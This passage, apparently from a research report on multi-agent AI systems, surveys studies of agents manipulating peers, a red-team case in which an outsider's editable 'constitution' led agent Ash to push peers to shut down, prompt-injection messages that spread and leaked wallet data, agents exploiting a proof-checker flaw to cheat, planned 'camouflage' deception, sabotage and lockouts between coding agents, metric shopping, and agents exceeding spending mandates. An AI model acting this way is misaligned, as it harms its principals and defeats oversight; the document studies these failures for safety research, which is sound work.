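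Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages every scout's report and one that ignores the lying scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lying scout lied more often, the routing accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to about 0.62. In several scenarios, newer models generally came closer to the best achievable score.

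Every model faced the same kind of scripted liar, so differences between models reflect their ability to deal with a liar rather than their own skill at lying. But the script is easier to deal with than a real manipulator, who could report honestly for weeks and then lie once, when the stakes are high. Anthropic also tested only its own models.

### A fact that only one member knows

The second experiment uses a task that psychologists call a hidden profile, in which the facts every member knows point to the wrong choice and facts known only to individual members point to the right one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces the method to Stasser and Titus, who studied human groups, and notes that limits on time and effort typically keep people from sharing everything they know.

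Four agents might, for example, be choosing between two job candidates. All four know that Ana has better references than Ben, but only one knows that Ana has lost the licence the job requires. That agent has to realise that the lost licence is decisive and tell the others, who then have to believe it even though everything else they know favours Ana.

Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss choices in hiring, investment and property buying, and then vote. It ran 400 episodes with each model. A majority voted for the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts and decided alone chose the better option nearly every time.

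If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. The weaker groups did little better than chance at best, and some did clearly worse.

No agent in these groups lies. The failure isn't strictly an interaction harm, because the shared facts would probably have misled the four agents even if they had voted without talking. The groups missed a benefit that talking should have brought.

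The vote alone doesn't show whether the agent with the crucial fact stayed silent, spoke up and was ignored, or changed its mind. The last is a real possibility, since *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that an agent is most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer agrees with it. In the stricter task used by *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), every member has a fact hidden from the others and the group needs all of them, so a single silent member can cause a wrong decision.

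### Why suspicion helps the listener and hurts the group

In both experiments, one agent disagrees with several others. A listener does better by discounting the lone scout, which is lying, but the lone agent in the hiring group is right, and a group that discounts it hires Ana. Telling agents to be more suspicious of their peers would reduce the influence of both. Anthropic concludes that adjusting only how much agents trust one another would fix one failure and worsen the other.

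The cases differ in what the other agents could know. Scouts A and B saw the same road as D and reported something different. The other agents in the hiring group have no information about Ana's licence, so their silence isn't evidence against the claim. An agent would get both cases right if it checked whether anyone who could know had contradicted the claim. This check would not expose the dealer's invented rival buyer, because nobody else in that conversation could contradict the story.

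Basta and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference between good judgement and mere stubbornness. Let H be the share of valid corrections to which an agent gives way, and F the share of wrong challenges to which it gives way. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The number d′ measures how well the agent tells correction from manipulation, and c measures its general reluctance to give way. Suppose an agent accepts 80% of valid corrections and 40% of manipulative ones, which gives d′ = 1.09 and c = −0.29. After a warning to be careful, it accepts 60% and 20%, so d′ is still 1.09 but c has risen to +0.29. Manipulation now succeeds half as often, but only because the agent has become more reluctant to accept any correction, including valid ones.

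Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only if a fresh check or verifiable content supported the change. The instruction mainly changed how readily the models gave way, and it made only one of them better at telling correction from manipulation. Without the instruction, only the GPT-6 models told the two apart well. When a challenger cited a source that the model couldn't consult, five models gave way more readily and four became worse at telling correction from manipulation. The challengers were simulated users, so the results may differ when the challenger is another agent.

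Agents can also base trust on a peer's record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), agents judged their peers by earlier interactions and relied heavily on those judgments. When the experiment led them to trust the wrong peer, their accuracy dropped, although DeepSeek V3.2 still answered 66.7% of questions correctly. Judging peers by their record is better than treating them all alike, but it gives a manipulator a reason to build a good record first.

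### An adversary inside the team

BAD-ACTS, a benchmark Nöther and colleagues first released in August 2025, tests what happens when an adversary controls one agent in a team. The teams work in five simulated environments: travel planning, personal assistance, writing financial articles, writing software and debating the answer to a question. The core set contains 238 harmful actions, such as buying something without permission, deleting files or putting false information in an article.

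In each run, one agent, the adversary, keeps up its normal role while trying to get a peer to carry out one of these actions. The benchmark leaves out cases in which the adversary could take the harmful action itself. All agents in the team use the same model, and each takes a turn as the adversary. The table gives the share of harmful actions that at least one adversary got a peer to carry out.

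| Model | All environments | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 81.7% | 70.1% (personal assistance) | 90.5% (travel) |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.9% (debate) | 87.4% (articles) |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 51.9% (debate) | 82.3% (articles) |
| Llama 8B | 67.6% | 48.3% (personal assistance) | 89.7% (software) |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4% | 38.8% (software) | 81.3% (articles) |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 42.4% (articles) | 81.2% (software) |
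| Command-R | 48.6% | 12.2% (personal assistance) | 70.7% (articles) |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 13.0% (debate) | 94.6% (travel) |

These rates are higher than the chance that any particular agent would succeed, because one success among several possible adversaries is enough to count. They show whether a team has a weak spot somewhere, which is what an owner needs to know when they can't predict which agent an attacker will capture.

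Newer and more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate. Llama 70B did worse than Llama 8B, and GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o mini. Nöther and colleagues also found that models producing better work were generally easier to lead into harmful actions. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, was led into harmful actions much less often than Qwen2.5 overall, but more often in travel planning. None of the models in the table is from 2026, so the benchmark doesn't show how current models would do.

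The trend in BAD-ACTS is also hard to interpret because the adversary and its targets use the same model, so a more capable model makes the manipulator better and also changes the target. Ko and colleagues varied the two separately. They found that a fixed target's accuracy fell further when its adversaries were more capable, and that upgrading the target helped it hold up against weaker adversaries. Anthropic's test with a scripted scout is consistent with this, since newer models did better when the scout's lies did not improve. Capability seems to help both the manipulator and the target, and BAD-ACTS measures only the net effect.

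### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat service Discord. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how one researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which he did not own, to write a "constitution" with him for managing the chat server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text.

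After someone added new rules, the agent Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and sent a series of emails to one of them, Flux, to persuade it. Ash also removed people from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained what it meant, although nobody had told Ash to share the document.

Shapira and colleagues did a case study to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They mention that Ash refused roughly half the time, but that fraction mostly reflects the researcher's method, because he kept revising his text after refusals until Ash complied. The setup also went against the software's own security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

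Other attempts failed. When a researcher asked an agent to broadcast a hostile message to its peers, the agent recognised the message as an attempt to extract data and refused. A researcher also emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that was supposedly compromised, and then reassured each other. If the story had been true, the same check would have led them to trust the impostor.

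### Whether manipulation requires intent

Ash was a victim of manipulation when it adopted the outsider's rules. Whether it was also a manipulator when it wrote to Flux depends on what intent means for an agent. Smith and colleagues require intent, because they define influence as deliberate and strategic steering. Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" and "refused" only to describe what an agent visibly does, and make no claim about its inner life.

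A definition of manipulation needs some notion of aim, because otherwise every honest mistake that misleads another agent would count. There is a good argument for leaving intent out, since the café owner loses the same money whether the dealer's agent lied about a rival buyer or misread an old email. But the remedies are different, because better data can correct a mistake, while an agent that gains from misleading others will find new ways to do so after someone corrects the first one.

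A workable compromise is to require that the agent have an aim, but not a conscious one. The aim can be in the agent's instructions or its own plan, or it can show in how the agent adjusts its messages to get the result. By that standard, Ash manipulated Flux, because Ash was following a rule to get other agents shut down, even though the aim came from someone else.

Agents' written plans are the most direct evidence of manipulation. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. In its reasoning, one Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program pass for a rival's and called this "camouflage". In another run, an Opus 4.8 agent admitted that it had behaved badly towards its peers by hiding a program. Both agents came up with their plans to deceive on their own, since their assignment was to rewrite the program.

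Asking agents whether they lied is less reliable. Smith and colleagues asked agents after each run whether they had said anything they believed to be false. The share of false claims that agents acknowledged ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Investigators can therefore learn something from an admission, but almost nothing from a denial by a model at the low end of that range.

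When an agent has left no plan and made no admission, the pattern of its errors can help show whether it aimed to mislead. Honest mistakes should favour the agent about as often as they hurt it, so by chance alone, 18 or more of 20 false statements would favour it only about once in 5,000 times. Such a pattern doesn't prove an aim, because the agent may have been working from a biased source. A stronger test is to rerun the task with the agent's incentive removed or reversed. If the false statements disappear or change direction, the agent was fitting them to its interest. The drone experiment by Huang and colleagues did not include this comparison.

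An investigator also has to show that the message changed what the target did. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tests this by comparing the target with an agent that works alone and has the same amount of computing. It also has the target answer immediately after reading the message, before it can write out reasons that might only justify a choice it has already made.

An agent can manipulate another using only true statements. In another experiment by Smith and colleagues, two research agents shared a forum, and one had a hidden goal of drawing the other towards an unproductive line of work. Persuasion made the target more likely to change direction, by 21 percentage points on average and by more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. Checking each claim for accuracy could miss this kind of manipulation, because the evidence for it is the concealed goal together with a result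 that the target's principal would have rejected.

Ash shared the constitution with its peers although nothing in its instructions called for that, and there is no sign that it hoped to gain anything. The outsider was still manipulating Ash, but the document's spread from Ash to its peers is closer to copying, which does not require a manipulator.

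## Copying between agents and identical choices

An agent that copies a peer may have learned a method it didn't know, or concluded from the peer's example that nobody enforces a rule. Agents can also act alike without any contact, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice when given the same task. Cutting a message channel stops copying but doesn't prevent identical choices.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

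Anthropic's article on emerging multi-agent systems has several examples of identical choices. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work within shared code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

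Two agents built on the same model may produce the same odd title in separate runs, so a match doesn't reliably show that one copied the other. If two students handed in essays with the same odd title, their teacher could be fairly sure that one had copied.

An investigator therefore needs to know how often an agent makes the same choice when working alone. Suppose an agent alone in a fresh copy of the project picks "mvp-game-loop" in 60% of runs. Thirty such agents would produce 18 matching names on average without copying. If a lone agent picks the name in only 10% of runs, thirty would produce about three, and about 15 of 18 matches would need another explanation. Anthropic doesn't report this rate, but the agents started simultaneously, which left little time for copying.

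Identical choices do the most damage when agents share a scarce resource. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

A system that can handle 100 requests a second would cope with three programs that each send 30 (90 requests) but fail with four (120). An agent tested alone would probably make the same choice and cause no trouble. The solo baseline would then be high for the choice and zero for the harm, so an assessor has to measure both.

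Identical choices also weaken any check that relies on several agents. If three reviewers each independently miss a certain flaw 10% of the time, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. Three copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it as often as once in 10 cases. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

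Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

### A hundred agents and 71 problems

A Google DeepMind study that the press covered in September 2026 shows how a bad method can spread and how differently copies of one model can react to it. In the study, 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

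According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent had its own mathematician persona. The agents had a shared bulletin board, private messaging and a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it. The first accepted proof of a problem closed that problem to the other agents.

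In just under an hour, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within about 27 minutes, agents had exploited the flaw to claim the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents cheated without first refusing, and five refused at first but cheated later. Another 24 reported or opposed the cheating, and 62 never noticed it. Kumari (2026) gives the same breakdown in *Can AI agents police each other?*

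The headline figure of 14% makes the agents look more resistant than they were, because most of them never faced the choice. Of the 38 that noticed the cheating, 14 (37%) joined in, and more might have done so if the problems had lasted longer than half an hour. All 38 ran on the same model with the same ban on cheating, yet most opposed the cheating, so their personas, or what each had read and done by then, must have made a difference.

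Agents clearly learned the method from their peers. Those looking for good technique in the library found the false proofs, figured out how they worked and saved the method in their own notes. Kumari adds that agents passed it on in private messages.

The five agents that switched to cheating late are the best evidence that agents can also take a peer's example as permission. One agent saw its peers cheat without consequence and concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". But the five were also losing a competition for problems, because every false proof removed a problem that an honest agent might have solved. A rerun that kept each problem open after the first solution would show whether agents still switch to cheating without that pressure.

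The agents that objected audited the library, posted warnings, filed bug reports and organised a boycott. Kumari reports that they could not remove false proofs or reopen problems, and that nobody read their complaints during the run.

The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed this audit without preventing the cheating. The claim about cheating is too strong, because although the agent that found the flaw would presumably have cheated anyway, the others would have had to find it themselves. To estimate the difference, we would need to know how often an agent working alone on the same problems finds and uses the flaw, and neither press account gives that figure. The Next Web does report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

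### Ideas that agents pass on

Agents can also pass on goals and beliefs. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead agents who adopt them to spread them further. In the first setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote an idea. The researchers used an LLM to rewrite those instructions over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best. They counted another agent as converted only if its own memory file clearly advocated the idea when the project ended.

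Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to the idea that AI systems should dominate humans, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were not. Even converted Gemini agents rarely took the most serious actions.

The second setting was a chain of brief meetings between two agents. After each meeting, both agents forgot the conversation and kept only their files. If an agent carrying an idea passes it on with probability p at each meeting, the number of carriers grows when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents. With p = 0.5, for example, 100 carriers that each meet three new agents produce 150 new carriers.

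Papadopoulos and colleagues also spread messages that asked agents to carry out a specific action, such as creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency. About 88% of carriers saved the message among their standing instructions, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The rest saved it elsewhere and passed it on in 17% of meetings. Most of their failures occurred because they overlooked or ignored the message when they next started work. The overall rate was near 50%, so these messages would spread if each carrier met more than two others.

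Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them, even after the researchers tried to develop messages that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the agent carrying the idea to abandon it. Many ideas also lost their original content as agents retold them. After several retellings, a message about American dominance had become one about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system.

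Papadopoulos and colleagues found that messages alone did not keep spreading in a simulated social network, because agents trusted posts less and other posts diluted the idea. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread ideas but no evidence that any were very successful. They call the risk real but currently limited.

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe a way for a bias to pass between agents with no visible sign for a warned agent to recognise. They instructed one agent to favour a certain number. The number has no visible connection with lions, but in the small model they tested, a preference for it made "lion" a more likely answer to a question about favourite animals. That agent talked to a second, the second to a third, and so on along a chain of six agents. The researchers discarded the few conversations that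 mentioned lions.

Any odd conversation can change a model's answers, so the fair comparison is with conversations about randomly chosen numbers. Compared with those conversations, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often, the third five times as often and the sixth twice as often.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues picked numbers that made the model either less or more truthful, then tested a chain of three agents on questions that invite common misconceptions. The third agent answered 73.8% correctly after the first kind of number and 74.2% after the second. The same model scored 78.7% without any conversation. Talking about numbers therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points, while the hidden bias accounted for only 0.4 points.

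Anderson considers the ideas in *Mind Viruses* easy to mitigate at present, and the hidden associations in *Thought Virus* much harder to filter or monitor. That is plausible, because a message about a number contains no harmful idea for a filter to detect. But Weckbecker and colleagues support this point mostly by argument, and their main experiments don't run a filter on the messages. The associations differ from model to model, so agents built on different models should be harder to bias this way as a group.

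In both studies the researchers planted the idea, so neither shows how often harmful ideas arise and spread among agents on their own. Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

### A rumour on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary use, on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, had spent weeks posting in forums, exchanging messages and trading. The agents used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A researcher playing an attacker started each incident, but the agents did most of the spreading.

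In one test, a single message asked an agent to send back its principal's private wallet data and forward the request to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. A later post by Microsoft Research describes messages passing through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives the number as six.

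In another test, the attacker got one agent to post a false claim that a peer was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that had posted it. Some agents invented supporting details. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

All this apparent evidence came from one invented claim, so the number of agents repeating it didn't make it more likely to be true. The scale of the reaction is harder to judge because Microsoft Research doesn't say how many comments an ordinary popular post attracts.

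Good habits spread on the platform too. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had previously worked. Microsoft Research reports this as an early sign and gives no refusal rates from before and after the manifesto.

### Whether bad company or prior inclination explains the cheating

Agents may appear to copy one another when those already inclined to cheat have simply found one another, a possibility Anderson raised about the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose 20 of 100 agents will cheat whatever their peers do, and the other 80 never will. A hidden message board attracts 15 of the cheaters and four of the honest agents. The board would look very harmful even though it influenced no agent, because 15 of its 19 readers would cheat (79%), compared with five of the 81 non-readers (6%).

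If the experimenter instead shows the board to 50 agents picked at random, about ten of them will cheat, and so will about ten of the other 50. Picking the agents at random separates the board's influence from the agents' existing inclination to cheat. Testing agents alone and changing the model help distinguish copying from identical choices that agents make independently.

| Test | If agents copy | If one model makes identical choices | If inclined agents find one another |
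|---|---|---|---|
| Run every agent alone | The behaviour becomes rarer | It stays about as common | It stays about as common |
| Show a peer's example to agents picked at random | It becomes more common among those who see it | No difference | No difference |
| Replace some agents with a different model | It can spread to the new agents | It stays mostly with the original model | It depends on the new model's own inclination |

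*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) ran a randomised test of this kind. Agents worked in teams with a peer that was deviant, honest or silent, and some teams were monitored. The table gives the rate of cheating.

| Peer | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Deviant | 70.0% | 62.4% |
| Silent | 64.3% | 61.4% |
| Honest | 59.0% | 52.4% |

A deviant peer raised the cheating rate by about six percentage points without monitoring and by one point with it. Both effects are small compared with the cheating rate of 61% to 64% when the peer stayed silent. Peers had no influence on the three models that cheated most. The GPT agents never read the peer's message because they submitted their work as soon as it passed the tests.

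These results favour inclination as the explanation, but some agents treated the peer's conduct as a rule of the group. They wrote of "the team norm", and one Kimi agent concluded from the peer's message, "That validates the approach." The evidence for the honest peer's effect is weaker than the table suggests, because in a separate set of 60 teams that mixed different models, agents cheated slightly more with an honest peer (65.0%) than with a silent one (60.0%).

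*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides stronger evidence for copying, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Reward hacking means earning credit from a check without doing the task properly. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. If agents had cheated only because of their own inclinations, the pattern of cheating would not have depended on which agents were connected.

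Yet cheating also arose in teams that began with an empty record and so had no example to follow. A single sentence explaining how the system accepted work was enough to make agents cheat when they were alone. Agents may therefore copy one another less because everyone seems to be cheating than because they learn something about the checker, such as that it lets a certain trick through. An agent that can discover this by itself can cheat without seeing another agent do it.

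The studies may disagree because their agents differed in how much they could learn from a peer. In the randomised test, most agents cheated even with a silent peer, so an example of cheating could add little. In DeepMind's study, the flaw was probably hard to find, since the agents solved 37 problems before one of them came across it, and the library then made the method available to all of them. If so, copying matters most when agents rarely cheat alone because they lack the method, not because they would refuse to use it.

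It also limits how far the reassuring result in *Mind Viruses* applies. A warning there protected agents against ideas that didn't help with their assigned work, but a shortcut that earns credit is more tempting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated once they could see in the record that the trick had been accepted. DeepMind's agents had a ban on cheating in their own instructions, but 14 of the 38 that noticed the trick ignored the ban.

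Peers can also improve an agent's conduct, which the agent's own inclinations alone can't explain. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to the group. Qwen contributed nothing on its own but cooperated in every round when it played with four cooperative models under an elected manager. Without a manager, a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent still had 99.5% cooperation over 20 rounds, but cooperation broke down when there were two defectors.

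## Negotiations that end where no principal wanted

An agent that bargains has to know when to walk away. A principal's reservation price is the worst price at which they would still rather have a deal than none, so it is a maximum for a buyer and a minimum for a seller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of bargaining agents, define the zone of possible agreement as the range between the two. If the seller's reservation price is r<sub>s</sub> and the buyer's is r<sub>b</sub>, a price p suits both exactly when

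r<sub>s</sub> ≤ p ≤ r<sub>b</sub>.

When r<sub>s</sub> is higher than r<sub>b</sub>, the zone is empty and the right outcome is no deal.

A mandate is the authority a principal gives an agent, including what to seek, which limits to keep and when to ask before acting. The reservation price is a fact about the principal, but the agent has only the information in its mandate, which can be out of date, incomplete or wrong.

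### A price of 95 and a bill of 110

Suppose a café owner will pay at most €100 in total for a coffee grinder, and the dealer will accept €80 or more. Their agents agree on €95 for the grinder plus €15 for a service plan. Both agents report success because they compare only the grinder's price with their principal's limit. The owner pays €110, which is €10 over her limit, so she would have preferred no deal.

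Better deals were available. At €95 without the plan, she would have paid €5 less than her limit and the dealer would have received €15 more than his minimum. If she wanted the plan, €85 for the grinder and €15 for the plan would have met her limit exactly. The dealer gains from the larger bill only if she doesn't dispute it and return the grinder, which would leave him with a used machine and an angry customer.

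If the buyer's agent adds the plan just as often when it buys the grinder from a web page at a fixed price, the bargaining didn't cause the error.

Bargains go wrong in at least five ways:

- Exceeding the mandate: the agent agrees to terms its principal ruled out, such as a total of €110.
- Trading away an unstated interest: the agent gives up something the principal cares about but never mentioned, such as a grinder quiet enough for a small room.
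- Disclosing the limit: the agent reveals the most it can pay, and its peer asks for nearly that much.
- Conceding to end the conversation: the agent takes a poor offer when it could have held out for a better one.
- Settling a conflict by giving up the task: agents with incompatible instructions make peace, and some of them drop what their principals asked for.

### Limits that agents break

Recent models rarely break their limits when bargaining over a single price. Zhang and colleagues had 13 models bargain with a simulated counterpart that never broke its own limit. In 600 episodes per model, no price was within both sides' limits, so the model could only reach an agreement by breaking its own. Twelve models never agreed in those episodes, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed about once.

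Deals with several terms are harder to check. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, each contract set a quantity and a total payment, so a buyer's agent had to estimate sales before it could tell whether a contract would lose money. Both sides had instructions to reject any contract that would lose money, but the weakest group of models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B) accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

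GPT-4o-mini was also one of the twelve models that kept to their limit when negotiating a single price. The difference suggests that weak agents often break limits because they misjudge what a contract is worth. The arithmetic in the grinder deal is much easier, but the agent still has to realise that the limit applies to the sum.

*The Automated but Risky Game* gives rates for nine older models that bargained over real products.

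| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary shopping. In one of the five budget settings, the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, so any deal broke at least one side's limit. No buyer went over budget when the budget was at or above the retail price.

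An agent can also follow a spending limit that no longer applies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a company that mistakenly authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller is another organisation, so the company can't reverse the purchase on its own and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

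A buyer's agent that bargains with several sellers at once can also buy more than it needs. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) finds that bargaining this way lets the agent concede less in each conversation, because it needs only one seller to accept. Suppose five sellers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a low offer for a grinder. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83%. But the chance that two or more accept is about 47%, and if every offer is binding, the café would then have bought more than one grinder. The paper recommends separating tentative offers from binding ones and enforcing price caps outside the language model.

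### What agents don't know and what they give away

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees. Each agent learned about its principal from an interview of less than ten minutes and could not consult the principal again. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its principal already owned. Nobody had mentioned the first snowboard, so the purchase broke no instruction.

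A longer interview might have prevented this, but an agent that knows more about its principal can also reveal more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, some sellers' agents asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers' agents answered, although they had been instructed not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers' agents then quoted prices near the budget, even when the budget exceeded the retail price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

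If the grinder has a list price of €90 and the café owner's agent reveals a limit of €100, the dealer's agent might ask for €99. The café owner would then pay €9 more than the list price. When budgets were 20% above retail, every model sometimes paid more than the retail price, except GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models.

The owner could protect herself by giving the agent a false limit of €90. The agent can't reveal a true limit it doesn't know, but it will also turn down any deal between €90 and €100, which she would have accepted.

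### Conceding too soon

How often an agent closes deals is a poor measure of how well it negotiates. In Zhang and colleagues' episodes where a mutually acceptable deal existed, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached agreement 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 99.3% of the time. But in the deals it made, Doubao kept only 52% of the available gain, compared with 70% for Opus. If a seller would accept as little as €80 and a buyer would pay up to €100, those shares mean the buyer would pay €89.60 when represented by Doubao and €86 when represented by Opus.

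Agents bargained worse when their counterparts sent friendly or hostile messages. Zhang and colleagues had 13 models bargain with simulated counterparts, some of which wrote messages that revealed their mood and strategy, while others gave little away. The messages had no effect on the prices the counterparts offered or accepted, so the extra information could only help an agent. Yet all 13 models kept a smaller share of the gain against the more revealing counterparts. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for four of the models the loss could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that warm messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining brittle.

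An agent may concede to a friendly counterpart because agreeing ends the negotiation sooner, or because it treats friendliness as a reason to be generous. An assessor could test the first explanation by telling the agent that the conversation will last a fixed number of messages whatever it agrees to. If the agent still concedes as much, it isn't doing so to finish sooner.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' agents sometimes kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. This happened mainly when weaker models had low budgets. Walking away would have given the principal the same result sooner.

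### Three agents converting the same program

A buyer and a seller can often agree on a price between their positions, but some instructions leave no room for compromise. Anthropic created such a conflict by having three copies of a model rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. It did not tell the copies about one another. Each had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model it tested.

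Agents built on every model soon assumed that their peers were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, in some cases by blocking a peer's access. This harm came from the interaction, since an agent working alone would have had no peer to sabotage.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What counts |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent locks its rivals out |
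| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The agents reach none of these endings |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

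Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force and then undone the lockout. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force more quickly.

Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to a failure to consider what the other agents wanted. The agents that made peace had recognised that their peers were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. This explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by telling all three agents about the conflicting instructions at the start. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 then stopped escalating, they had probably escalated mainly because they misread their peers.

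*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights, a combination it considers rare in normal use. It therefore treats the experiment as evidence of how such conflicts develop, and warns against using the 98% figure to estimate how they end in practice. However, Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployments inspired the design.

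### Whether the truce is a success

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene, much as three sensible employees with contradictory orders would.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the dispute themselves with a contest over which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that its peers would accept as neutral but on which Rust would probably win. One agent told itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

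The choice of criterion can decide such a contest. Suppose the Rust version answers a request in 5 milliseconds and the TypeScript version in 20, but the firm's staff need ten days to make a typical change in Rust and two in TypeScript. If no customer can notice the 15-millisecond difference, ease of upkeep matters more to the firm, but an agent instructed to deliver Rust has an incentive to propose speed as the criterion.

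One could reasonably call the contest a success, since it stopped the sabotage and left one working program. Performance is a benefit to users, though not the only one. An agent that never gave up its instructions would also be dangerous, because the alternative in this experiment was often a lockout or an endless conflict.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that the delegation failed despite the successful truce, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for through an agreement they took no part in. The losses alone are weak support for this claim. The three instructions were incompatible, so any outcome, even one chosen by a manager, would have disappointed at least two users.

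The stronger objection is that none of the agents had authority over the choice of language. The winner had also tried to pick criteria that favoured it. The users might have known something decisive, such as which language their staff could maintain, but the contest gave them no chance to say so.

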